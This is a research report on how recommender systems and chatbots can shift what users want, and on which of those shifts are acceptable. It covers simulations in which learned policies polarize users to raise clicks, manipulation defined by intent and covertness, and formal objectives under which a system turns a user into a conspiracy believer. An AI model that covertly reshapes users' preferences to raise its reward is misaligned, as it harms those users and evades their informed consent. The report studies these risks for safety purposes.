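# Estimating and penalizing the preference shifts that AI systems cause

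## How a system can change what its users want

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a particular person sees from a collection too large to browse. Recommenders fill the home pages of video sites, order the posts in social feeds, choose the next song and suggest products in online shops. Over months, what people see can change what they like. A company that installs a recommender therefore has some influence over its users' tastes, whether or not anyone there considered this. This report covers research on how to predict that influence before a system goes live, decide which part of it is unwanted, and train systems that cause less of it. Most of the work concerns recommenders, but some concerns chatbots, where a reply replaces the list of items and the user's reaction replaces the click.

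### Slates, choices and policies

Large recommenders often work in two stages. As Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues describe in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (2026), a fast retrieval model pulls plausible candidates from the catalogue, and a slower ranking model sorts them. The top few items, called the slate, appear on the screen. The user picks one or none. The platform logs the slate and the pick, and engineers train the next version of the system on those logs.

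The policy is the rule for choosing the next slate based on what the system has observed about a person. Retraining the ranking model changes the policy, and so does slightly adjusting how much a "like" counts. The logs only contain reactions to items that some policy selected, so each policy also affects the data used to build the next one.

### Reward, and how far ahead it reaches

Training requires a reward, which is a number that measures how well a slate went. Platforms mostly build it from engagement, meaning observed use such as clicks, likes, watch time, replies and return visits. In their music recommender, Matveev and colleagues give one point for a like, plus a tenth of a point times the share of the song that the listener heard. A song that plays to the end therefore scores 1.1 if the listener likes it, and 0.1 if it plays in the background without a like.

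Reinforcement learning methods search for the policy with the highest total reward over a sequence of steps. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) describes the usual way to apply this to recommendation. The state is the user and their history, the action is the item shown, the reward is the user's feedback, and the transition is the recommendation's effect on the state. If showing an item changes the user's preferences, that change is part of the transition, so the search can find policies that raise reward by changing preferences.

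The total is normally a discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Matveev and colleagues set γ to 0.9, so a like ten songs from now counts for about a third as much as a like now. Long-horizon training maximizes such a sum over many interactions. If γ is zero, only the next response matters, and the training is called myopic.

Recommender systems differ in how far ahead they optimize. Retrieval models are typically trained myopically, to predict the next item. Even some deployed systems labelled "reinforcement learning" only align the policy with an existing ranking model. *RecoMind* (2025), a framework for training recommenders against simulated users, lists cost and risk among the reasons companies hesitate to switch to reinforcement learning. But objectives are becoming longer-term. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through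 Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's approach. The company wants to maximize return visits, but these are sparse, arrive late and can rarely be traced to any one recommendation. So its engineers reward behavior they can observe sooner and that correlates with later return, such as saves and deeper exploration from one pin to the next. Pinterest now uses these rewards in its home feed, related pins, search and notifications.

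In randomized tests, the new rewards raised both engagement and retention, which is good evidence that they work as intended. But these gains could come either from Pinterest serving users better or from users' interests drifting towards what Pinterest serves well, and a longer horizon gives any such drift more time to increase the reward.

### Why engagement scores miss a change of taste

In the slides for a conference talk on *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues put dry journalism at one end of a scale and sensationalized news at the other, and ask where different policies would move the same group of readers. The paper models a person's preferences at a given moment as a list of numbers that assigns a value to every possible item. The engagement an item earns is its value under the preferences the person has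 *at that moment*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader values dry reporting at 0.8 and lurid headlines at 0.2. A policy that shows her dry reporting scores 0.8 per visit. After half a year of lurid headlines, her values have swapped, and a policy that shows her lurid headlines also scores 0.8 per visit. The score doesn't reflect the change in what she wants. If her new taste is slightly stronger than the old one, say 0.9, showing her lurid headlines scores higher than showing her dry reporting did. Carroll and colleagues call such metrics "preference-change-agnostic", meaning that a system could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still appear to perform well, as long as the person stayed engaged.

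Asking a user whether she is satisfied is of limited help, because even a sincere yes reflects preferences that the system's policy has shaped.

### Why some tastes pay better than others

A system can gain by changing its users' tastes because some tastes lead to more engagement than others. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons for this difference. First, platforms have more content for some tastes than for others. A platform with a million celebrity clips and forty lectures on Byzantine coins can keep a celebrity fan busy for years, but will run out of lectures for a coin enthusiast within days. Second, someone with a passion for one kind of content engages more than someone who is mildly interested in everything.

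*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can rise because its predictions improve or because its users become easier to predict. Users as a group can become easier to predict without anyone's tastes changing, if people with unusual interests leave. Average preferences on a platform can therefore change a lot even when no individual's preferences do, so estimates of preference shifts based on those averages can mislead.

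A simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, shows how the gain can arise. The recommender makes thirty recommendations to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for either of the others. Simulated users polarize when they are shown an article from the opposing side, becoming more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a ceiling of 75%. The policy that the algorithm learned for left-wing users spends roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their political leaning. In the second quarter it shows them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom click. After that, it gets more clicks from them because they have become more partisan.

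Recommending a right-wing article in place of a left-wing one reduces expected clicks by 0.3. If twenty recommendations remain and later clicks are not discounted, a lasting rise of just over 0.015 in the chance of each later click more than makes up for that loss. A myopic policy would never make this substitution, because it maximizes only the chance of an immediate click.

Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed the polarizing response into their simulated users, based on some studies of social media, and chose a simple learning algorithm that provably converges on the best policy. Their experiment therefore shows that if people respond this way, polarizing them is part of the policy that maximizes clicks, although this was not the case for the simulated centrist. It does not show whether real people respond so strongly, or whether the larger neural-network systems that companies run would find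 the strategy. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how often undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

### Preferences, and the things that resemble them

The word "preference" has no fixed meaning in this literature. Kasirzadeh and Evans use it interchangeably with "opinion", "belief" and "interest", which is harmless in their simulation but causes considerable confusion elsewhere. A preference has shifted when a person values something differently even with circumstances, beliefs and mood held the same. This differs from a change in behaviour, belief or mood alone. Someone who watches ten videos about boilers in January has changed their behaviour, most likely because their boiler broke. Someone who reads everything about a local river after coming to believe, wrongly, that it is poisoned has changed a belief. Someone who wants only comedies after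 a bad day has changed mood. Carroll and colleagues cite separate studies in which changing what people see altered their behaviour, beliefs, moods and preferences, and their model treats preferences as one component of a larger internal state.

A recommender system's logs record the slates it showed and what users clicked, but users who want different things can click on the same items. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she cares about politics, and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The system has the same data on both until it shows them an article on federal politics, which only Alice is likely to read.

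People also choose things they don't want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from this whether to refill the bowl, because the guest may love chips or may be hoping that somebody will take them away. In the paper's model, each user has an impulsive self, which moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a reflective self, whose judgement counts as the user's real preference. The platform tries to make users happy but can observe only engagement. Some changes to the content that raise engagement make users happier, and others make them worse off.

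Nobody's preferences change in that model. The chips problem is a gap between what people do and what they want, and it would exist even if their wants never changed. Preference shift is a further problem, in which the wants themselves change. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a researcher who hopes to detect a shift has to infer wants from clicks at two different times. This requires a choice model, which is an assumed formula for how likely a person with given preferences is to pick each item on a slate. Carroll and colleagues concede that what they recover in this way is a hidden variable behind behaviour in the moment, and that it captures long-term preferences poorly. In the chips example, their method would probably infer that the person likes chips.

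### Incentives and side effects

A system can change what its users want because the change helps it meet its objective, or the change can be a by-product of what the system does. Researchers call the first case an incentive and the second a side effect, and the remedies differ.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact test for whether a system has an incentive to influence its users. In one example, a recommender is rewarded for clicks and chooses posts that may influence a user's opinion. The test keeps the posts the system actually shows, but gives the user the opinion that a different selection of posts would have produced. If this changes the expected number of clicks under every optimal policy, the system has an "instrumental control incentive" on the user's opinion, which means that influencing the opinion is a route to reward. In a causal diagram, such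 an incentive is possible exactly when a path of arrows runs from the choice of posts through the opinion to the clicks. The diagram alone doesn't show how strong the incentive is.

Side effects fail this test. Suppose a system is rewarded only for getting a reader to click on one article, and reading it leaves her gloomier about her city. The system changed her outlook, but the change wasn't a means to anything, because the system gets no reward for her later clicks. Myopic training turns many effects on users into side effects in this sense, but the effects can be just as large.

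It is also hard to keep a system myopic. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if the learning process would actually produce the behaviour. Myopic training can leave an incentive present but hidden. The researchers trained twenty simulated news recommenders in parallel, each learning only to predict the current click. Every ten steps, they replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This outer loop of selection made the simulated users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and the simulation guaranteed some drift because every article shown raised interest in its topic. Still, the outer loop resembles ordinary engineering, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) suggests that the usual cycle of training, retraining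 and tuning might similarly push myopic systems towards long-term manipulative strategies if those strategies raise profits.

Krueger and colleagues caution in a footnote that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences is different from one with an incentive to *preserve* them. The second would resist changes that come from good arguments or new evidence, and hardly anyone wants that.

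### Predicting, judging and training against a shift

Carroll and colleagues divide the work into three tasks that later authors can take up separately: predicting the preference shift that a policy would cause, judging whether the shift is unwanted, and training policies that avoid unwanted shifts. All three tasks depend on a counterfactual, a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

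Predicting the shifts a new policy would cause requires a model of how preferences change, because the logs come from old policies. An engineer may ask how today's users would change from now on if the new policy took over. But those users have already spent years with the old policy and may have shifted under it, so the engineer may prefer to ask how the same people would have turned out if they had used the new policy from the start. Answering that requires first estimating what they wanted before they encountered either policy.

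People's preferences change even without a system's influence, so it is hard to judge how much of a change the system caused. A user who starts watching gardening videos in April may have been steered to them, or may have recently got a garden. The induced shift is the part of the change caused by the system's policy. It is the difference between how her preferences changed and a baseline, which is how they would have changed under some other arrangement. Choosing the baseline is itself hard, and nobody can observe both outcomes in the same person. A randomized experiment can compare groups of people under two policies, but only after someone has run both policies on real users.

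Estimating induced shift is most demanding during training, because the penalty must be computed for every candidate policy that the search tries. Almost none of those policies will ever be deployed to real users, so a model of how people change has to predict, thousands of times, how preferences would develop under both the candidate and the baseline. Where that model is wrong, the penalty will be wrong too, and a search for high reward will tend to favour the policies whose effects the model underestimates.

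## Philosophical arguments about which preference changes are acceptable

Penalizing unwanted preference shifts requires deciding which shifts are unwanted. People want many of their preferences to change, and a penalty on every change would also penalize good teaching. Philosophers have proposed several criteria for telling acceptable changes from unacceptable ones, but these criteria often conflict.

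A music service might gradually mix jazz and folk into the playlists of a listener who knows only pop, until she loves all three. A feed might show a man conspiracy videos until he believes them and wants to watch little else. A tutoring program might choose exercises so well that a bored pupil comes to love mathematics. Most people would welcome what the tutoring program did, object to what the feed did, and see little wrong with what the music service did. A criterion for acceptable preference changes that contradicts these judgments needs a good argument.

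Some changes are easier to judge because they come from learning. If the pupil wants to study mathematics only because she has found out that engineers need it, her new preference is better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with genuine value change, where the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones. The man in the second case has acquired both false beliefs and a new appetite, and correcting the beliefs might not remove the appetite.

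### Endorsement beforehand

One clear advantage of judging a change by a person's earlier preferences is that the change hasn't affected them yet. If a change may go ahead only when the earlier person would have approved, a system gains nothing by manufacturing approval later. The man who became a conspiracy believer would have refused that change, and the listener might well have agreed to hear more jazz. But the pupil who found mathematics boring would probably have declined any offer to make her care about it.

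*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts another difficult case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he will hate the life. An assistant that served only his original wish would motivate him to become a poet and then to remain one, however miserable he became. Parfit distinguished the "present-aim theory", on which people should act on the aims they have now, from the "self-interest theory", on which they should do what is best for them in the long run. The self-interest theory might spare Derek this misery, but it requires some account of what is best for him.

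A defender of prior endorsement could reply that a preference change is acceptable if the earlier person would have approved of it with full information. This doesn't help with Derek's case, because he wants to be a poet even if it makes him less happy. It might help with the pupil's, because she has no idea what enjoying mathematics is like. But the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences casts doubt on this reply. These experiences change what a person values, and nobody can fully know what they are like before having them. Becoming a parent is the standard example. The pupil likewise can't fully know what enjoying mathematics is like until she enjoys it.

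Richard Pettigrew proposes a way to make decisions when one's values may change. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the philosophy blog Open for Debate that summarizes his book of the same name, he treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. The present self decides for all of them. It should give some weight to future selves' values because its decisions affect them, and perhaps to past selves' values because of the sacrifices they made. Pettigrew leaves the exact weights open.

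On this view, the pupil can reasonably give some weight to the mathematician she might become. But Pettigrew writes about people who choose for themselves. A recommender's choices also influence which future selves will exist. If those selves count, a system trained on their satisfaction can do well by turning users into people who are easy to satisfy.

### Endorsement afterwards

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the term "nudge" for steering people's choices without removing any options, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". If the judgement that counts is the one people make after they have changed, the test is appealing because only then have they lived with the result. A pupil is glad that she came to love mathematics, and a listener is glad that she discovered jazz. But a man whose feed changed his views is glad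 too, because he thinks it showed him the truth. The influence produced the approval that is supposed to justify it, so a system that is good enough at changing people will always pass the test.

*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses this flaw in cases where a nudge leads to a transformative experience. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) adds that in such cases people might be happy with their choice either way. If the listener had instead become an expert on pop, she might have been just as pleased, so her approval doesn't show that broadening her taste was better.

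People's approval can also mislead when nobody has tried to influence them. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines adaptive preferences, which form when people unintentionally come to want only what they can have. Suppose the music service loses its licence for folk music and its listeners soon stop missing the genre. They may sincerely say they are satisfied, but this is poor evidence that they lost nothing of value.

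Pettigrew's remedy, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe it, is to require that the person approve of the change both before and after it. The feed fails this test because the man's earlier self would object. The pupil's earlier self might object to the tutor as well, but Pettigrew distinguishes local utilities, which are a person's values at one moment, from global utilities, which also give some weight to her values at other times. The test uses only global utilities, so a pupil who dislikes mathematics could approve of the tutor if she gives some weight to her later values. The drawback is that the verdict depends on weights that nobody can observe. A man who gave enough weight to his later values could approve of the feed by the same reasoning.

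### The process behind the change

Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that human values are malleable, that only some changes to them are legitimate, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. On her account, legitimacy depends on how the change came about, especially on how far the person directed it and could slow, stop or redirect it. Judging the process avoids having to choose between the old values and the new ones, which is difficult because someone judging by either set will usually favour that set.

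A stricter version of this criterion would accept a change only if it came through reasons that the person could inspect. The tutor does fairly well, since part of what the pupil comes to enjoy is seeing why a proof works. The music service does badly, because people don't usually come to love the saxophone through argument. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives a more serious example: graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking may tell smokers nothing new, yet they don't seem clearly manipulative. The natural reply is to weaken the requirement and allow influence without argument, as long as people can find out that it is happening and stop it. A music service with a clearly labelled "help me explore" setting that listeners can turn off would then pass.

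The conspiracy case causes the opposite problem for the strict version. Each video gives the man apparent reasons that he can inspect, and some of them may be true. Someone who wants to keep you off a plane can do it by telling you about real crashes. But the man can't inspect how the feed selected the videos, including which rebuttals it never showed him. A process test therefore has to cover how the system chose the content as well as the content itself.

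### Four axes of manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger) describes manipulation along four axes: incentives to influence people, intent, covertness and harm. In the paper, a system has intent if its behaviour looks like the product of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents, such as a harmful recommendation that a system makes once while trying out actions at random, and it makes no claim about consciousness.

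In Ashton's basic definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Foresight is hard to establish when the system's model of the world is hidden inside a neural network.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The paper treats it as a likely requirement for manipulation, because influence that people know about is persuasion if they meaningfully agree to it and coercion if they don't. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards a hidden objective, and tests whether an interface that discloses manipulation can counter its effects. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns against tying the two together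 too closely, since the proxy can backfire. Covertness is also hard to measure, because users may misunderstand how the system works, and asking them whether it changed them can prompt them to say yes.

For the fourth axis, harm, Richens and colleagues give a counterfactual definition: an action harms a person overall if she would have been better off without it.

In the three cases, harm matters most. A tutor that uses reinforcement learning to choose each exercise has an incentive to change its pupils, may act on that incentive systematically, and works in ways that a child is unlikely to understand. The same could be true of the conspiracy feed. Some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it is harmful. This avoids a political argument about which changes are bad, but it also makes the tutor a manipulator, even though a tutor that had no influence on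 its pupils would be useless.

### The person's welfare

It may be simpler to judge a change by whether it leaves the person better off. Paul and Sunstein suggest that welfare might settle some of the cases where people would be happy either way. The pupil gains skills and more choice of career, and the listener gains a little pleasure, but the man may lose friends, sleep and a reliable picture of the world, whatever he thinks of the change.

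The difficulty is defining "better off". If welfare means getting what one wants, the man is doing well, because the feed keeps giving him what he now wants. A defender of this criterion therefore has to appeal to goods that don't depend on his current wants, such as health, friendship or true belief. Someone then has to decide which goods count and how to weigh them against each other. People may largely agree in simple cases, but *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* expects that separating harmful changes in belief and preference from harmless ones will be politically fraught in realistic cases.

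Welfare can also conflict with autonomy. A career app might secretly turn a contented but poor cellist into a contented accountant with a good pension. She would be healthier, richer and no less happy, but many people would still think the app wronged her. A strict defender of welfare could accept the result. A more moderate defender could reply that control over one's own life is part of welfare, which brings back the process criterion as one item on the list.

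### Wishes about how to change

People also have preferences about their own preferences, which researchers call meta-preferences. A smoker may wish he didn't want cigarettes, and a bored pupil may wish she liked mathematics. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses the narrower term "preference-change preferences" for wishes about how one's preferences change. It cites Colburn's argument that unconscious methods of changing preferences are wrong because they leave people unable to understand why they want what they want. A separate 2022 paper by Ashton and Franklin argues in its title that solving preference manipulation in recommenders requires knowledge of meta-preferences.

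This criterion handles the three cases better than prior endorsement does. Someone can consistently ask a recommender to make her more interested in mathematics, and a listener can ask for help with her narrow taste. The man presumably never wanted to become a conspiracy believer.

But a system can change these wishes too. Conspiracy videos often teach viewers to distrust mainstream sources, so the man may come to wish he trusted those sources even less. The economist David George offers a partial answer. He argues that ordinary preferences change more often than preferences about preferences, and that the second kind can still serve as a standard as long as the two don't change together. That may hold for cigarettes, but it is doubtful for content that influences what people trust and what they want to watch at the same time.

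Some wishes to change oneself deserve no help, such as a wish to become crueller. A vague wish to read more poetry also shouldn't automatically override a strong desire to watch football tonight. Franklin and colleagues similarly argue that a weak meta-preference (a preference about one's own preferences) should be weighed against a strongly held ordinary preference.

The criterion does have the practical advantage that a platform can ask users about their preferences. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of Meta asking users how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month and having its recommender take the answer into account. The company could also ask later whether users approve of a change that has occurred, though its revenue may depend on ignoring the answers to both questions.

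### Closeness to natural change

Under the last criterion, a change is acceptable if the person would have changed in roughly the same way without the system. This avoids an explicit theory of what is good for people. The argument for it is that the music service bears little responsibility for the listener's interest in jazz if her friends would have got her into it by spring anyway.

The tutor fails this test badly because its purpose is to produce an interest that the pupil wouldn't otherwise have developed. The conspiracy feed could pass if the man's friends and relatives were already drawing him towards the same beliefs, because he would have ended up believing much the same things without it.

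Elster's adaptive preferences show a further weakness in keeping people's preferences close to how they would naturally develop. A girl whose school never expected girls to do well in mathematics may "naturally" stop wanting to study it, and a system that kept her preferences close to that path would help preserve her resignation.

Defenders of the criterion can make a weaker claim, that a large departure from natural change is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove that anything is wrong. This is a sensible use of the criterion, but people would still have to judge which changes are good. It also doesn't settle what counts as the absence of a system, which could mean random recommendations, a chronological feed or no platform at all.

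### The legal test in Article 5

European law is narrower than any of these criteria. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, under certain conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and this ban too requires distorted behaviour and significant harm.

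A changed preference is neither necessary nor sufficient for a breach. A system that tricks someone into one ruinous purchase could break the law without changing her preferences. The conspiracy feed might change a man's preferences completely and still be legal, if it used no banned technique or if nobody could show that significant harm was likely. Even if he later makes a harmful decision, he may make it willingly and in line with his new preferences, so a court would have to trace it back through months of recommendations to an earlier impairment.

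The tutor and the music service seem to fall outside the ban. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban applies only when all of its conditions are met, and it does not cover persuasion that is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

The word "purposefully" again raises the question of intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, published before legislators had settled the final text, proposes interpreting the word without attributing human-like reasoning to machines, so that it covers systematic patterns of manipulation but not chance occurrences.

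### What data can settle

Each criterion has a part that researchers can measure and a part that they can't.

| Criterion | What data can supply | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement beforehand | Answers to a question before the change | Whether the person knew enough for the answer to count |
| Endorsement afterwards | Answers to a question after the change | Whether the influence produced the approval |
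| Process | Records of what the system showed and withheld, and of which controls users had | Which kinds of influence are acceptable |
| Welfare | Differences in sleep, grades or mood between randomized groups | What belongs in welfare, and how to weigh it |
| Wishes about change | Survey answers about how people want to change | Which wishes to refuse, and when current wants should win |
| Closeness to natural change | An estimated distance from a baseline | Which baseline to use, and whether the natural change is good |

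Designers can combine criteria. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), for example, calls for value changes that people endorse on reflection, that rest on good evidence and that stay within limits on manipulation. Designers who combine the measurements still have to make the judgements in the right-hand column.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that people's ratings of an AI's actions, and the way those actions change the ratings, are not enough to determine which preference changes are acceptable. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once a workout has energized her, she rates it at +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her in future even when she is tired and doesn't want it. In a second case, the AI can show a man a conspiracy video that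 turns him into a believer, and his ratings change in the same way as Diana's. Many people would go by Diana's preferences after the workout but by the man's preferences before the video. A rule based only on the ratings and how actions change them must treat the two cases alike, so it will get one of them wrong.

One reply is that the numbers leave out relevant facts, such as whether the video was true or whether Diana could switch the trainer off. Carroll, Foote and colleagues agree, but they doubt that designers could collect all of them for something as open-ended as a social media feed, where the same system influences hobbies, travel plans and politics.

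The same difficulty arises when developers train a system on people's moral judgements and those judgements change over time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) notes that a gradual shift may come from people working out what they think, in which case their later answers deserve more weight. Developers have to know why the answers changed to choose between reweighting the training data, which would suit that case, and using methods that tolerate noise, which would suit answers that vary at random.

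## Formal models of whose preferences count when preferences change

To train a system by any of these criteria, an engineer has to write down a number for it to maximize and decide which preferences that number reflects: those a person started with, those she has at each moment, those she ends up with, or some mixture. Carroll, Foote and colleagues built a formal model to compare these choices. They examined eight objectives and concluded that each either rewards influence that people might well object to or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

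### A model in which the person can change

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a reinforcement learning task by its states, actions, transitions and rewards, with a single reward function scoring every step. A Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) adds the person's cognitive state, θ. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which scores the step from state s to state s′ under action a. The transition function gives the joint probability of the next s and the next θ, so the system's actions can change the person as well as the world.

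θ stands for everything about a person that affects how she would rate the system's actions. That includes beliefs, moods and biases as well as preferences, because current methods of learning rewards from human feedback can't reliably separate them. A change in θ is therefore not always a preference shift in the strict sense.

Any θ can rate any step, including steps that occur when the person has a different θ. For example, a sober person can have firm views on whether a bartender should serve him when he is drunk. An engineer could instead store θ in the state of an ordinary MDP and keep a single reward function, but the obvious choice scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment, which already assumes that those are the preferences that count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove that once someone has picked an objective, an ordinary MDP with the full history in its state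 can express it. Engineers can therefore train a system without the new model, but they need it to compare objectives before choosing one.

In the model, a policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the different courses θ could take, compared with an inaction policy that always does nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence, in the paper's sense, if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. This is broader than the control incentive of Everitt and colleagues because it includes side effects. For example, an objective that rewarded only random behaviour would create such an incentive if random behaviour changed people.

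A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal under every θ that the person could reach. Someone then has to choose which of the person's possible preferences the system should follow.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the paper's main example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. The two versions of Bob give these scores:

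| | System does nothing | System shows the content |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob wants the system never to show him the content, even if he becomes a believer. Influenced Bob wants the system always to show it to him, even when he has stopped believing. No policy is optimal for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Engineers could train the system on real-time reward, which scores each moment by the preferences Bob has at that moment. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximize total clicks work roughly this way. The motive is reasonable, because the person living through a moment seems well placed to judge it.

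Over one step, showing the content scores −100 and doing nothing scores 10. Over two steps, showing it twice scores 0, because Bob's later enthusiasm (+100) cancels his initial distress (−100), while doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps, showing it every time scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, and each further step widens the gap by 90. With a horizon of three steps or more, the best policy is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

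The result holds even if influenced Bob is less enthusiastic. If he rated the content at only 11, converting him would increase total reward from the 112th step on, though at 10 it never would. The paper proves a general version for cases with two reward functions in which the change is certain and irreversible. If the person's long-run average reward can be even slightly higher after the change than without it, every policy that is optimal for real-time reward will change the person once the horizon is long enough.

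A defender of real-time reward could say that if the scores are right, converting Bob is best, and that if it isn't, original Bob should have given the first exposure a lower score. Over a hundred steps, he would have to score it below −8,900 to prevent his conversion. But influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, original Bob would have to lower his further, and this would continue without end. The defence also assumes that the scores of different selves are on a common scale, which philosophers and economists dispute.

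Another example casts more doubt on that assumption. A woman has two possible cognitive states. In her initial state, she scores the system's inaction at 5 and its influence at 0. In the other state, she scores both 20 points higher, so inaction gets 25 and influence gets 20. Over three steps, constant inaction earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Real-time reward therefore favours influencing her, even though she prefers inaction in both states.

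### The eight objectives

In the table below, r(θ, t) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give to step t. Steps run from 0 to n − 1, and the person's actual state is θₜ at step t and θₙ at the end. The best policy maximizes the expected value of the formula. The last two columns show what that policy does over several steps with Bob, who starts as his original self, and with Derek, the man from Parfit's example who longs to be a poet but would hate being one.

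| Objective | Formula | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σₜ r(θₜ, t) | Convert him | Do nothing |
| Final | Σₜ r(θₙ, t) | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step, then stop |
| Initial | Σₜ r(θ₀, t) | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| Natural-shifts | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under inaction) · r(θ, t) | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| Constrained real-time | Σₜ r(θₜ, t), using only policies under which θ₀, …, θₙ₋₁ has the same distribution as under inaction | Do nothing | Do nothing |
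| Myopic | r(θₜ, t), for one step at a time | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| Privileged | Σₜ r(θ*, t), for one chosen state θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | A Pareto-efficient policy whose expected Σₜ r(θ, t) is at least as high as under inaction for every reachable θ | Do nothing | Do nothing |

The case for final reward is that people often judge better in hindsight. But a system can change the preferences they will have when they look back. Converting Bob is worthwhile even over a single step, because the converted Bob rates the content at 100, while the original Bob would have rated inaction at only 10. For Derek, the policy that scores highest makes him write poetry for as long as possible and stops encouraging him at the last step. He is ambitious again by the time of scoring, so he approves of all the poetry that made him miserable.

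Few engineers choose among these objectives deliberately. Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's replies and training favours the kind they prefer. If each word counts as a step, this resembles final reward, because people judge a reply after reading all of it, when it may already have swayed them. If a whole reply counts as one step, it resembles a myopic objective. Carroll, Foote and colleagues stress that these resemblances are loose and need idealized assumptions, for instance that the system's record of a person reveals her cognitive state.

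### The writer's curse and lock-in

Initial reward scores every step by the preferences the person had at the start. A system can still gain by changing those preferences, although initial reward is meant to prevent this by leaving the new preferences out of the score. Derek's case, which the paper calls the "writer's curse", is an example. The system changes his preferences because the change comes with the life he originally wanted. From then on, his real-time score is −10 at every step, but the system's total doesn't include it.

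The paper also gives the example of Charlie, who drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant trained on his initial wish makes him anxious about dehydration, until he aims for three units and so drinks two. Under his original preferences, this result is perfect and raises his score from −1 to 0, but under his new, anxious preferences it scores −5.

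Optimizing for initial reward can also stop people from changing when they should be free to. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when training begins, the optimal policy shows him conspiracy content forever and draws him back in if he loses interest. The paper calls this reward lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again every few months may not help, because if the system has maintained his beliefs, he will ask for the same content.

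Lock-in can occur even when the preferences involved are harmless. In a cooking game for a human and a robot, the paper describes a hypothetical player who at first enjoys only delivering finished plates. Putting an onion in a pot makes her like that job more, and after one onion she values both jobs equally. A robot trained on her initial preferences would have a reason to stop her from using that first onion, even when using it would raise the team's score.

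Natural-shifts reward reduces lock-in by scoring each step with the preferences the person would have had by then if the system had done nothing. The penalized objective that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed in 2022 draws on the same idea. If Bob starts as a believer, the highest-scoring plan is to show him one more round of conspiracy content and then none, since he would have lost interest by the next step if left alone. Natural-shifts reward makes no difference for Derek, because without the assistant he would have stayed ambitious and written no poetry, so his natural preferences are the same as his initial ones. It also doesn't support helping people develop beyond where they would have ended up anyway.

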